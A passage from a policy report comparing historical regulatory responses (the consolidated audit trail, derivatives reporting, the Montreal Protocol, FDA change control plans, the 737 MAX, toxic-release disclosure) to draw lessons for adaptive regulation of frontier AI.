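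The second remedy, a consolidated audit trail, took 14 years. The SEC wanted a single database that would follow every order from creation to execution or cancellation, to speed up investigations. Investigators had struggled to work out what happened on 6 May because the records were scattered among many markets. Crenshaw (2023), then an SEC commissioner, recalled that staff spent ten days gathering and analysing data on 19 billion traded shares, along with quotes for each millisecond of the day. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) presented the full findings only on 1 October.

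| Step towards the audit trail | Date |
|---|---|
| SEC proposes the rule | May 2010 |
| SEC adopts the rule | July 2012 |
| Exchanges and FINRA submit a first plan | September 2014 |
| SEC approves a revised plan | November 2016 |
| Exchanges choose a contractor | January 2017 |
| Exchanges replace the contractor with FINRA | February 2019 |
| Exchanges and FINRA report full operation | July 2024 |

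Most of these dates come from the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017). The work was technically hard, since thousands of firms had to synchronise their clocks. Sherwood News' *The SEC’s state-of-the-art market monitoring system* also reports a criticism of the design. The SEC left the exchanges and FINRA to plan the system and its funding, but they had reasons not to hurry, because FINRA already ran an older audit trail and the industry would have to pay for the new one.

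The SEC estimated in 2016 that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost $55.8 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). For privacy reasons, the SEC has let the exchanges remove investors' names and addresses from the database, so its staff still need older systems to identify people. In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money approved by Congress, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026).

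The audit trail has had some success. SEC staff used it to find two men who had made about $47 million over six years by trading ahead of a large investor's orders. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says in its *CAT Fact Sheet* (2025) that the SEC has found misconduct it could not otherwise have uncovered. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens. Sherwood News found that few published disciplinary cases mentioned the audit trail, and in most of those, firms were punished for failing to report to it.

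### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Two parties agree over-the-counter derivatives privately, outside an exchange. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the face value of these contracts grew from about $72 trillion in mid-1998 to more than $670 trillion in mid-2008. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, but the market did grow over that decade.

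On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, asked the public whether its rules for over-the-counter derivatives were still appropriate. Its chair, Brooksley Born, said in the announcement that the market had changed substantially over the past few years (CFTC 1998). The CFTC's document, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, asked questions and imposed no rules. On the same day the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC jointly declared "grave concerns" about it, according to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. They doubted that the CFTC had legal authority over much of the market, and feared that merely raising the question would make existing contracts legally uncertain.

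Critics also doubted the CFTC's competence. According to InvestmentNews, Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, said that other regulators knew more about finance than a commission created mainly to oversee agricultural markets. In July 1998, Brooksley Born warned that a bill before the House would prevent the CFTC from acting even in an emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*).

Within two months, Russia defaulted on its debt, and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, a committee member cited both events and the CFTC's move as reasons Congress had asked for an official study. In October 1998 Congress temporarily stopped the CFTC from writing new rules in this area. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, recommended keeping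 most of these contracts outside the CFTC's control. The heads of the four agencies, including a new CFTC chair, signed the report, and Congress followed that recommendation in 2000.

In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet demands for cash on derivatives it had sold, and the US government rescued it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required firms to report these contracts to central databases. Reporting began at the end of 2012, more than 14 years after the CFTC's warning.

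The first data were hard to use because firms reported in inconsistent formats. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said his staff could not find in them the enormous positions behind JPMorgan's $6 billion loss the year before. Earlier reporting might not have prevented the crisis. It could have shown how much risk AIG had taken on, but officials who trusted the market in 1998 might have seen the figures and still done nothing.

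### Which conditions recur

| Case | Legal power before the change | Expert staff | What forced the change | Regular data | Time to a working measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | None before 1838 | None until 1852 | Repeated explosions | Mainly press reports | 28 years from the first bill |
| Recombinant DNA | Over research grants | Yes | Scientists' own warning | From funded laboratories | 2 years from the 1974 letter |
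| AIDS drugs | Over all sales | Yes, but too few | Epidemic and protest | Companies' trial results | 11 years from the first AIDS reports |
| Trading halts | Over exchanges | Yes | Flash crash | Yes, but scattered | 5 weeks from the crash |
| Audit trail | Over exchanges | Yes | Flash crash | Yes, but scattered | 14 years from the proposal |
| Derivatives | In dispute, then removed | In dispute | 2008 crisis | Almost none | Over 14 years from the warning |

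The response times are measured from different starting points, so they can be ranked only roughly, but the quickest responses all came from agencies that used powers they already had. The NIH attached conditions to its grants, and the SEC approved a rule for exchanges it already regulated. Responses took years when Congress had to create the power first.

Legal authority alone does not make a regulator fast, though. The SEC had authority over the exchanges when it began the audit trail, and OSHA has authority over workplace safety but is slow to use it. The trading halts were quick because they needed only a simple rule that the exchanges could program and were willing to propose. The audit trail took longer because competing firms had to build a large system together and agree on who would pay for it.

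A visible disaster can break a political deadlock, but legislators still have to work out what to do. The Moselle explosion led to a law that didn't work, and the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management was followed by less regulation. By 1852, Congress had 14 years' experience of bad inspections and knew much more about boilers. Paech draws a similar lesson from banking, contrasting the improvised handling of Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when regulators had procedures ready.

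Experts also need independence from the people they check. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 and the drug reviewers of 1992 both depended on industry money, but only the inspectors' work was plainly worthless. Inspectors relied on fees from individual owners, who could hire someone else. Drug companies had to go through the FDA, whose reviewers received a salary whether or not they approved a drug. Any plan in which AI developers hire their own auditors could have the same problem as steamboat inspection.

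Regulators seem to need data less for their first response than for their later work. The SEC approved its circuit breakers almost four months before it published its full findings on the crash. But without good data, a regulator can't tell whether a measure works or find the next danger before it causes harm.

### What AI has and what it lacks

Public authorities have some legal power over AI, chiefly under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. But while the FDA can keep a drug off the market until it has reviewed the tests, no US agency can do the same with a new frontier model.

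Requiring approval before sale affects companies' incentives as well as the regulator's strength. Drug companies paid for more reviewers because slow reviews cost them sales. An AI developer that needs no permission to release a model loses nothing when the regulator is short of staff, so it has little reason to pay for more staff.

AI also has some of the necessary experts, but most work for the developers, and outside evaluators such as METR are short of staff. Regulators sometimes lack criteria too, as the inspectors of 1838 did. For example, the EU's technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time.

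Data on AI should be easier to collect than they were on the rivers, because developers can log what their models do. The main obstacle is that the companies largely control access to the data. Officials would also have to agree on a common format to compare developers. Experience with derivatives and the audit trail suggests that they should settle the format and funding before they demand large amounts of data.

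No single AI accident is known to have killed as many people as the Moselle explosion. Recombinant DNA is the precedent for acting without a disaster, but the NIH paid for much of the research it wanted to restrain. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government can't control them by threatening to withdraw grants.

Paech also points out that financial supervisors after 2008 could at least agree that they wanted stability, while governments that regulate digital technology disagree about how to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Better technical coordination won't remove that disagreement.

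### The case against the analogies

These five cases can suggest how regulators catch up, but they can't show how often, because they are not a random sample. Historians tend to write about technologies that caused conspicuous trouble and that someone eventually brought under control. A list with more cases like leaded petrol, which companies began selling in 1923 and the United States did not ban for road vehicles until 1996, would make catching up look less likely. One that included aviation accident investigation or the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals would make it look more likely. Technologies that regulators handled quietly from the start rarely appear on such lists.

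The older industries also moved more slowly. Travel on the western rivers doubled about every three and a half years between 1825 and 1838, and the face value of over-the-counter derivatives doubled about every three years. Even the number of daily trades in New York-listed shares took around 16 months to double. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The older figures measure use and METR's measures ability, but that makes the contrast sharper for steamboats. Langlois and colleagues note that builders had settled on a standard engine by the end of the 1830s and then improved it gradually. A fixed pressure limit and an annual test made sense in 1852 because inspectors were regulating a design that had barely changed for over a decade, but a fixed test for AI models could be obsolete within a year.

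The most serious objection is that some harm can't be reversed. Congress could learn from the failure of its 1838 law and try again because each explosion, however terrible, destroyed only one boat. Share prices recovered from the flash crash within minutes, and exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades. But a developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. If someone used a model to make a pathogen that spread widely, the first disaster could be far worse than any that forced regulators to act in these cases.

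This objection applies most strongly to waiting for a disaster and much less to using legal powers early, as the NIH did. The NIH could easily pause experiments and then loosen its rules as evidence came in, and some proposals to slow AI development aim to create a similar period for gathering evidence. That approach would be harder to copy with AI. A few years of safe laboratory work gave biologists some reason to relax about the same experiments, but a safe year with today's AI models is weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

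## How can rules be written so that they change with the technology?

Congress could write a boiler test into the steamboat law of 1852 because boilers were changing slowly. For a faster technology, lawmakers can use adaptive regulation, which means deciding in advance who may change a rule, on what evidence and within what limits, so that each change doesn't need a new law. Governments have tried at least six designs of this kind, mostly outside AI. Most of them move power from the legislature to an agency, experts or the companies themselves, and most objections are about how those groups will use it.

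### One duty written three ways

Suppose that in December 2024 a legislature wanted developers to find out, before releasing a model, whether it could break into computer networks. It could have written the duty in any of these forms:

- A fixed rule: the developer must run 40 named hacking exercises, each of which takes an expert about an hour, and may not release a model that solves more than half.
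- A principle: the developer must take reasonable care to find out whether the model could cause serious harm, and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable.
- A delegated standard: the developer must run the tests on a list that a safety agency publishes and revises every six months, and may not release a model that exceeds the agency's limits.

The fixed rule would have worked well at first, because developers would have known exactly what to do and, by METR's measure, the best public models of late 2024 still failed most tasks that take an expert an hour. By late 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person a week. Every leading model would then exceed the limit, however good its safeguards, and the legislature would have to ban them all or repeal the rule. If the rule only made developers publish their scores, the scores would all be close to 100% and wouldn't show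 which model was more dangerous.

The principle would still apply to every new model without rewording. But a few dozen short exercises might have been adequate testing in 2024 and would have been careless by 2026, and no one could say when that changed. A developer that wanted to save money could choose easy tests and call them reasonable, and a court might settle the dispute years later. The uncertainty also hurts honest firms, especially small ones that can't afford lawyers to predict how a judge will rule.

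The delegated standard could have kept up if the agency had produced four good revisions in two years. At METR's latest rate, the length of the tasks models can complete grows about threefold in six months, so the tests would have been a little out of date between revisions but still useful. But even METR has struggled to keep its own tests hard enough, and if the agency had fallen behind, developers would in effect have faced a fixed rule again.

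### Updating a treaty without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The first version was weak. Developed countries had to cut CFC production only by half by 2000, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. But the treaty let its members tighten the limits by "adjustment". The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* gives the procedure:

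1. Members start from regular expert assessments of the science, the available technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends them any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. They try to agree by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

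In 1990 the members used this procedure to cut the CFC limit for 2000 to zero. They also agreed to meet in 1992 to speed up the schedule, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* records, and that year they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. They have since adjusted other limits, most recently in 2018. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Adjustments were not the only reason, since chemical companies also found substitutes faster than many people had expected. But without adjustments, each tightening of the limits would have needed ratification country by country.

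Adding a new chemical to the treaty's lists still requires that slower route, an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records that eight years after members agreed on an amendment in Beijing, only 132 of 191 had ratified it.

Binding a country to future decisions also weakens democratic control. The US Congress accepted this for adjustments by including them in its legal definition of the treaty, but it did not include the members' other decisions. This mattered in a dispute over methyl bromide, a pesticide. An environmental group argued that US regulators had violated those decisions by allowing too much new production. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the decisions. It reasoned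 that treating them as law would raise the constitutional problem of Congress handing lawmaking to an international body. Congress can also limit what it has accepted. In 1998 it ordered a phase-out of methyl bromide no stricter than the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year.

A similar clause in an AI treaty could let the parties update numerical limits on known dangers, but rules on new kinds of danger would have to wait for ratification. Even an adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect, which is a long time in AI.

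### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA faces a narrower version of the problem with medical software that learns from data. A maker that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again, which discourages improvements. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so that the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they may have.

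Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from scans, shows how this works. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. The maker then added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan the FDA had approved, the new version could be at most ten percentage points worse than the original. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version recognised 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the update passed the test set out in the plan.

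Some of the researchers work for the maker, so the company largely evaluated its own update, although it couldn't choose the passing threshold afterwards. And if a company tests many successive updates on the same patients, one will eventually look better by luck.

Few makers have used the option so far. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The main limitation is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that this is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Most authorised devices still run fixed algorithms. By April 2026 the FDA had not authorised any that used generative AI, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential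 Opacity* (2026), so such plans are untested on the systems that change most.

The EU's AI Act lets a provider update a high-risk system without a new assessment if it described the change in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, so a company may not learn that its description fails to cover an update until a regulator says so.

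For frontier models, approval in advance would suit changes of a known type, such as retraining a filter that blocks questions about weapons. It would work badly for a new model, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

### A duty in law and the detail in a code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups.

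The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and define the levels of risk it will not accept. It must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Before releasing a model, it sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The code requires up-to-date testing methods but doesn't fix a list of tests, so better tests can replace old ones without a change to the Act.

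Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies have to justify their own methods to the Commission. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of requirements that went beyond the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how it will treat a company whose tests are up to date but too lenient.

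Soft law means standards, codes and pledges that no authority can enforce directly. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant helped to compile 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019. About 30% publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcing or implementing them, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. *Soft law 2.0* shows that the survey defined mechanisms broadly, counting staff training and internal committees as well as checks by outsiders. Programmes that mentioned a mechanism may not have used it. The survey ended before developers began publishing safety frameworks, so the figure may not describe today's pledges.

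Soft law can work when companies have a reason to comply. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created age ratings to keep the government from stepping in. Insurers, research funders and journals can also make compliance a condition of coverage, funding or publication. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* concludes that the more effective programmes had credible indirect enforcement and seemed legitimate to the people they affected. Companies have a stronger incentive to follow the EU code than most soft law, because the Commission can enforce the duties behind it.

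### When the industry does the checking

Codes and delegated standards rely on expertise held mostly by the companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to end up serving the industry it covers, because a few firms with much at stake try harder to influence it than members of the public, who each have little at stake. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that this "capture" can happen without corruption, simply because the firms know more than the regulator.

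Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known recent failure of such an arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff to do all this work itself. For the MAX, Boeing wrote software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far, using readings from a single sensor. Some FAA specialists never learned of the change, and the agency did not fully reassess the system. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

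The employees who checked designs for the FAA still depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of them perceived undue pressure. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

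The MAX case shows that regulators need to hear about every important change after a first review, and need enough experts of their own to recognise which changes are important. It doesn't show that regulators must do everything themselves, because delegation had coexisted with a very good safety record for decades. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf. The EU code partly addresses the same weakness by requiring independent outside evaluators in many cases, though the developer usually chooses them.

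### Deadlines with automatic defaults

An agency with the power to write a rule may still fail to write it. In 1976 the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to issue its main rules on hazardous waste, but the agency took more than three years. When Congress amended the law in 1984, it prepared for more delays by specifying what would happen if the EPA missed a deadline.

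The amendments banned companies, in stages, from burying or dumping hazardous waste on land unless it met treatment standards, which the EPA had to set. The EPA had until November 1986 to set standards for solvents and dioxins, and until dates in 1988, 1989 and 1990 for successive thirds of a long list of other wastes. Lawyers used the term "hammers" for the defaults that applied if the EPA missed these later deadlines. Missing the 1988 or 1989 deadline would bring restrictions on landfilling the wastes concerned. If a listed waste still had no standard on 8 May 1990, companies could not dispose of it on land at all.

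The hammers removed companies' incentive to use years of objections and lawsuits to delay rules they disliked. Those companies now needed the EPA to finish, because the default that would otherwise apply was stricter than any likely standard. The agency issued the last large set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline.

The EPA's speed had drawbacks, however. The agency left some of the wastes whose rules were due in 1988 to the weaker restrictions and came back to them later. In 1992 a federal court struck down part of the 1990 rule because some of the treatment it allowed did not reduce the danger enough. Legislators also have to be willing to tolerate the default. If an agency's delay would halt every AI release, developers would press lawmakers to postpone the date. EU lawmakers postponed dates in the AI Act when its technical standards were late.

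*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) proposes automatic defaults for AI, citing the hazardous waste law. In the hacking example, the legislature could decide that if the agency misses a deadline for revising its tests, developers may release only models that an independent evaluator judges no more dangerous than those already on sale. Developers would then have a reason to help the agency finish on time.

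### Supervised trials

Sometimes a regulator doesn't yet know what a good rule would be. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a "regulatory sandbox", in which a company can try a new financial product on real customers under supervision. The company must submit a test plan and show that the product is new and could benefit consumers. The FCA assigns a case officer and agrees with the company on terms such as the number of customers, the length of the trial and compensation for anyone who loses money. The FCA can grant a restricted licence or relax some of its own rules, but it can't suspend an Act of Parliament. At the end the company reports its results and either stops or seeks permission to sell more widely.

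In the first two rounds of its sandbox, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications, and 41 companies went on to test. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to similar companies outside it. This suggests that supervision reduced uncertainty for investors. It doesn't show that consumers were safer or that the FCA wrote better rules, which would be more relevant to AI safety.

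The AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Freyer and colleagues argue that their value depends on whether policymakers use what they learn to change the rules for everyone. Small trials are also unlikely to include rare misusers. If one user in a million would misuse a model to attack a hospital, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. A sandbox could still expose common faults and teach officials how a system works, but testing for rare and severe misuse requires experts who deliberately try to cause it.

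### Thresholds under review

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. Legislators often define them by training computation, because developers can estimate it before a model exists. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

As developers find better methods, they need less computation to reach a given level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, the requirement would halve 36/8 = 4.5 times in the three years after the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, falling by a factor of 2⁴·⁵, or about 23. A developer could then match a 2023 model at the EU's threshold with about 4 × 10²³ operations,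 which is far below the threshold. At the same time, as computing gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including models well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones.

The EU and California both have procedures for updating their rules. The Commission can change the EU threshold itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects, usually within three months. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. California's procedure gives elected representatives more control but will probably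 be slower.

Rules that are easy to change are also easy to remove. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, without a new law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What US courts now allow

American agencies have less freedom to adapt old laws than they had when Congress wrote most of those laws. From 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still give weight to an agency's expertise. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court had already ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political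 significance.

This makes it risky for an agency to regulate AI by stretching general words in an old law, and gives companies more reason to sue if it tries. Adaptive rules are still possible because, under *Loper Bright*, Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term or decide what is "reasonable". In 2025 the Court also upheld a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission to set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The FDA's change control plans are also fairly secure legally because Congress authorised them by name.

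A law on AI testing would therefore need to specify that the agency may change the list of tests or the computing threshold, by what procedure and within what limits. The dispute in *Loper Bright* arose from a small gap in a statute. Congress had let a federal agency place observers on fishing boats to monitor the catch, but had not clearly said whether herring boats had to pay for them. The agency made the owners pay, at up to about $710 a day, and they sued. Legislators who want inspectors inside AI companies should specify who pays for them.

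## Can publicity alone change what firms do?

Adaptive rules need somebody with the legal power to make and change them. Publishing a company's record takes much less legal power, and governments have tried it with factories, restaurants, water utilities, mines and hospitals. Economists who measured the results found that firms changed their behaviour in several of these cases, usually by a modest amount. However, the most famous success now looks doubtful, and one scheme probably harmed some of the patients it was meant to protect.

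### How a published fact reaches a firm

Suppose a newspaper reports that a chemical plant releases more toxic gas than any other in the state. Some customers may switch to a competitor, if there is one. Investors may sell the company's shares if they expect the news to cost it money, through lost customers or a clean-up. Neither group has to care about pollution for its own sake.

Residents may complain to their representatives, who can tighten the law or ask a regulator to investigate the plant. A company that expects this may cut its emissions to avoid it. Neighbours who fall ill can also sue, and the published figures may help them show what the plant released and when the company knew.

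Publicity can also change a company from the inside, even if no outsider reads what it publishes, because managers don't always know their own record. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) write in *Full Disclosure* that when a US law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said they had focused on total pollution for the first time. Staff who already want cleaner operations can also use the figures to argue for them.

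A firm that changes because it fears legislators or judges is responding to their legal power, even if the body that published the facts has no powers itself. A test of publicity alone would involve only customers, investors and the firm's own managers, and the studies rarely come close to that.

### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues studied 18 disclosure policies, 15 of them American, and described how a successful one works as an "action cycle":

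1. A law makes a firm publish information that it would otherwise have kept back.
2. Customers, investors, workers or residents take in the information and change what they do.
3. The firm notices the change and understands the reason for it.
4. The firm reduces the risk, and its next report shows the improvement.

The cycle can break at any step. People seldom seek out facts, so information tends to affect their choices only if it matters to them, reaches them when and where they choose, and makes sense to them. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions, but the safety sheets that US employers must provide on hazardous chemicals do not. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained, and those who understood the danger often could not easily change jobs.

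Specialists can sometimes use information that the public ignores. US banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending since 1975, and they now break it down by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers look at the data, but economists and community groups used it to document racial discrimination. The groups had most influence when a bank wanted to merge, because regulators then considered its record of lending to the local community. The banks were responding partly to publicity and partly to regulators who could block a merger.

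A firm may also misread the response or be unable to act on it. If a sugary cereal sells badly because shoppers are reading the nutrition label, its maker may blame a rival's advertising instead. Car makers can take three or four years to redesign a model that rolls over too easily. US employers must give 60 days' notice before closing a large plant, but by the time they give notice they have already made the decision.

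Disclosure can change what buyers and firms do without achieving its purpose. Shoppers who read labels might switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would change what firms sell without reducing heart disease. Fung and colleagues therefore judged policies by whether they achieved their aims. Of the eight they examined closely, they rated corporate financial reports, mortgage data and Los Angeles restaurant grades as highly effective. They rated nutrition labels, toxic release reports and chemical safety sheets as moderately effective, and hospital report cards and plant closure notices as ineffective. Their ratings relied on research available in 2007, and later work has undermined part of the evidence on restaurants.

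### When neglect stops paying

A simple inequality shows what publicity can and can't do. It is an illustration, not a result from any of the studies. Suppose that a precaution costs a firm *c*, that outsiders notice its neglect with probability *q*, and that the firm loses *S* if they do. A firm that cares only about money takes the precaution when

*c* < *q* × *S*

Here *S* includes everything that follows from exposure, such as lost sales, a lower share price, lawsuits and new regulation. Take a precaution that costs $1 million:

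| Situation | *q* | *S* | *q* × *S* | Does the firm take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes the firm's record | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 | No |
| A public body publishes it | 25% | $20 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Everyone knows, but almost nobody reacts | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |

Publicity works mainly by raising *q*, which can't go above 100%. If *S* is close to zero, even perfect information leaves the firm better off taking the risk. *S* can be that low when customers have no other supplier, or when the harm falls on someone else. For example, a developer's weak safeguards might help a criminal break into the network of a hospital that was never the developer's customer. The developer's customers may like a model that refuses fewer requests.

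Researchers can observe variation in both quantities. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) found that, across 25,523 US industrial plants, the press covered a plant's toxic emissions more when more newspapers operated nearby, which suggests that *q* is higher in those places. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that a restaurant's incentive to keep a clean kitchen depended on how many customers were likely to return, which affects *S*. Belonging to a chain also gave restaurants a reason to be clean, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation.

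The inequality leaves out two possibilities. A manager who learns from the firm's own figures that it is wasting expensive chemicals may fix the problem even if *S* is zero. A firm can also reduce *q* instead of the risk. In the second row of the table, suppose the firm could cut the chance of exposure from 25% to 1% by spending $50,000 on manipulating its figures. Hiding the problem would then cost $50,000 plus an expected loss of $200,000, a quarter of the price of fixing it. To prevent this, someone has to check the figures or punish firms for false ones.

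### Toxic chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress ordered manufacturers to report how much of each listed chemical their plants released, and the EPA to publish the results as the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting law didn't limit the releases, so the inventory is one of the closest things to a test of publicity alone, although other laws did limit some of the same pollution.

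The EPA released the first data in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether journalists and investors learned anything from them. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. On the day of the release, the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value relative to what the general movement of the market would have predicted.

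Under the inequality, a loss of that size could justify fairly cheap precautions but not completely rebuilding a plant. Share prices also can't show why investors cared. They may have expected customers to leave, or they may have expected stricter laws and more lawsuits, in which case the loss depended partly on legal power. Later research found similar reactions to other bad news. According to *News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information Disclosure*, companies lost 1.2% of their stock market value on average after negative environmental events. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that investors' reactions to the inventory differed by industry.

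Householders also seem to have learned from the data. Some earlier studies found that the inventory did not affect householders' behavior, but Sanders concluded that additional data led them to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

Reported releases fell by roughly 40% between 1988 and 1999, but showing that publicity caused the fall is much harder. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the inventory covered the whole country at once, which left no similar group of American plants outside it for comparison. As Bui pointed out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), people commonly credited disclosure with the reductions, but the research consisted mainly of studies of share prices.

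Part of the fall may also reflect inaccurate reporting. Plants calculate their own figures and may use estimates instead of measurements. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match what the monitors measured. They also used Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many kinds of data. Where amounts vary widely in size, about 30% usually begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented numbers often break this pattern. In the monitors' readings, higher first digits were similarly less common, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern.

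That does not prove fraud, since honest people who guess and round can also produce odd digits. Either way, the reported reductions are an unreliable guide to the real ones. Fung and colleagues describe companies that achieved "paper reductions" by changing their definitions or estimation methods. According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, as of January 2017 the agency screened reports for large changes in certain chemicals and for plants that had repeated the same quantities for more than two years. Such checks are more likely to catch careless reporting than a plausible false number.

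Measuring releases by weight caused another problem. Journalists used the inventory's totals to name the "worst" polluters, although a small amount of one chemical can be more dangerous than tonnes of another. A company that wanted to drop down the list had a reason to cut its heaviest releases first, whether or not they were the most harmful.

### Restaurant grades

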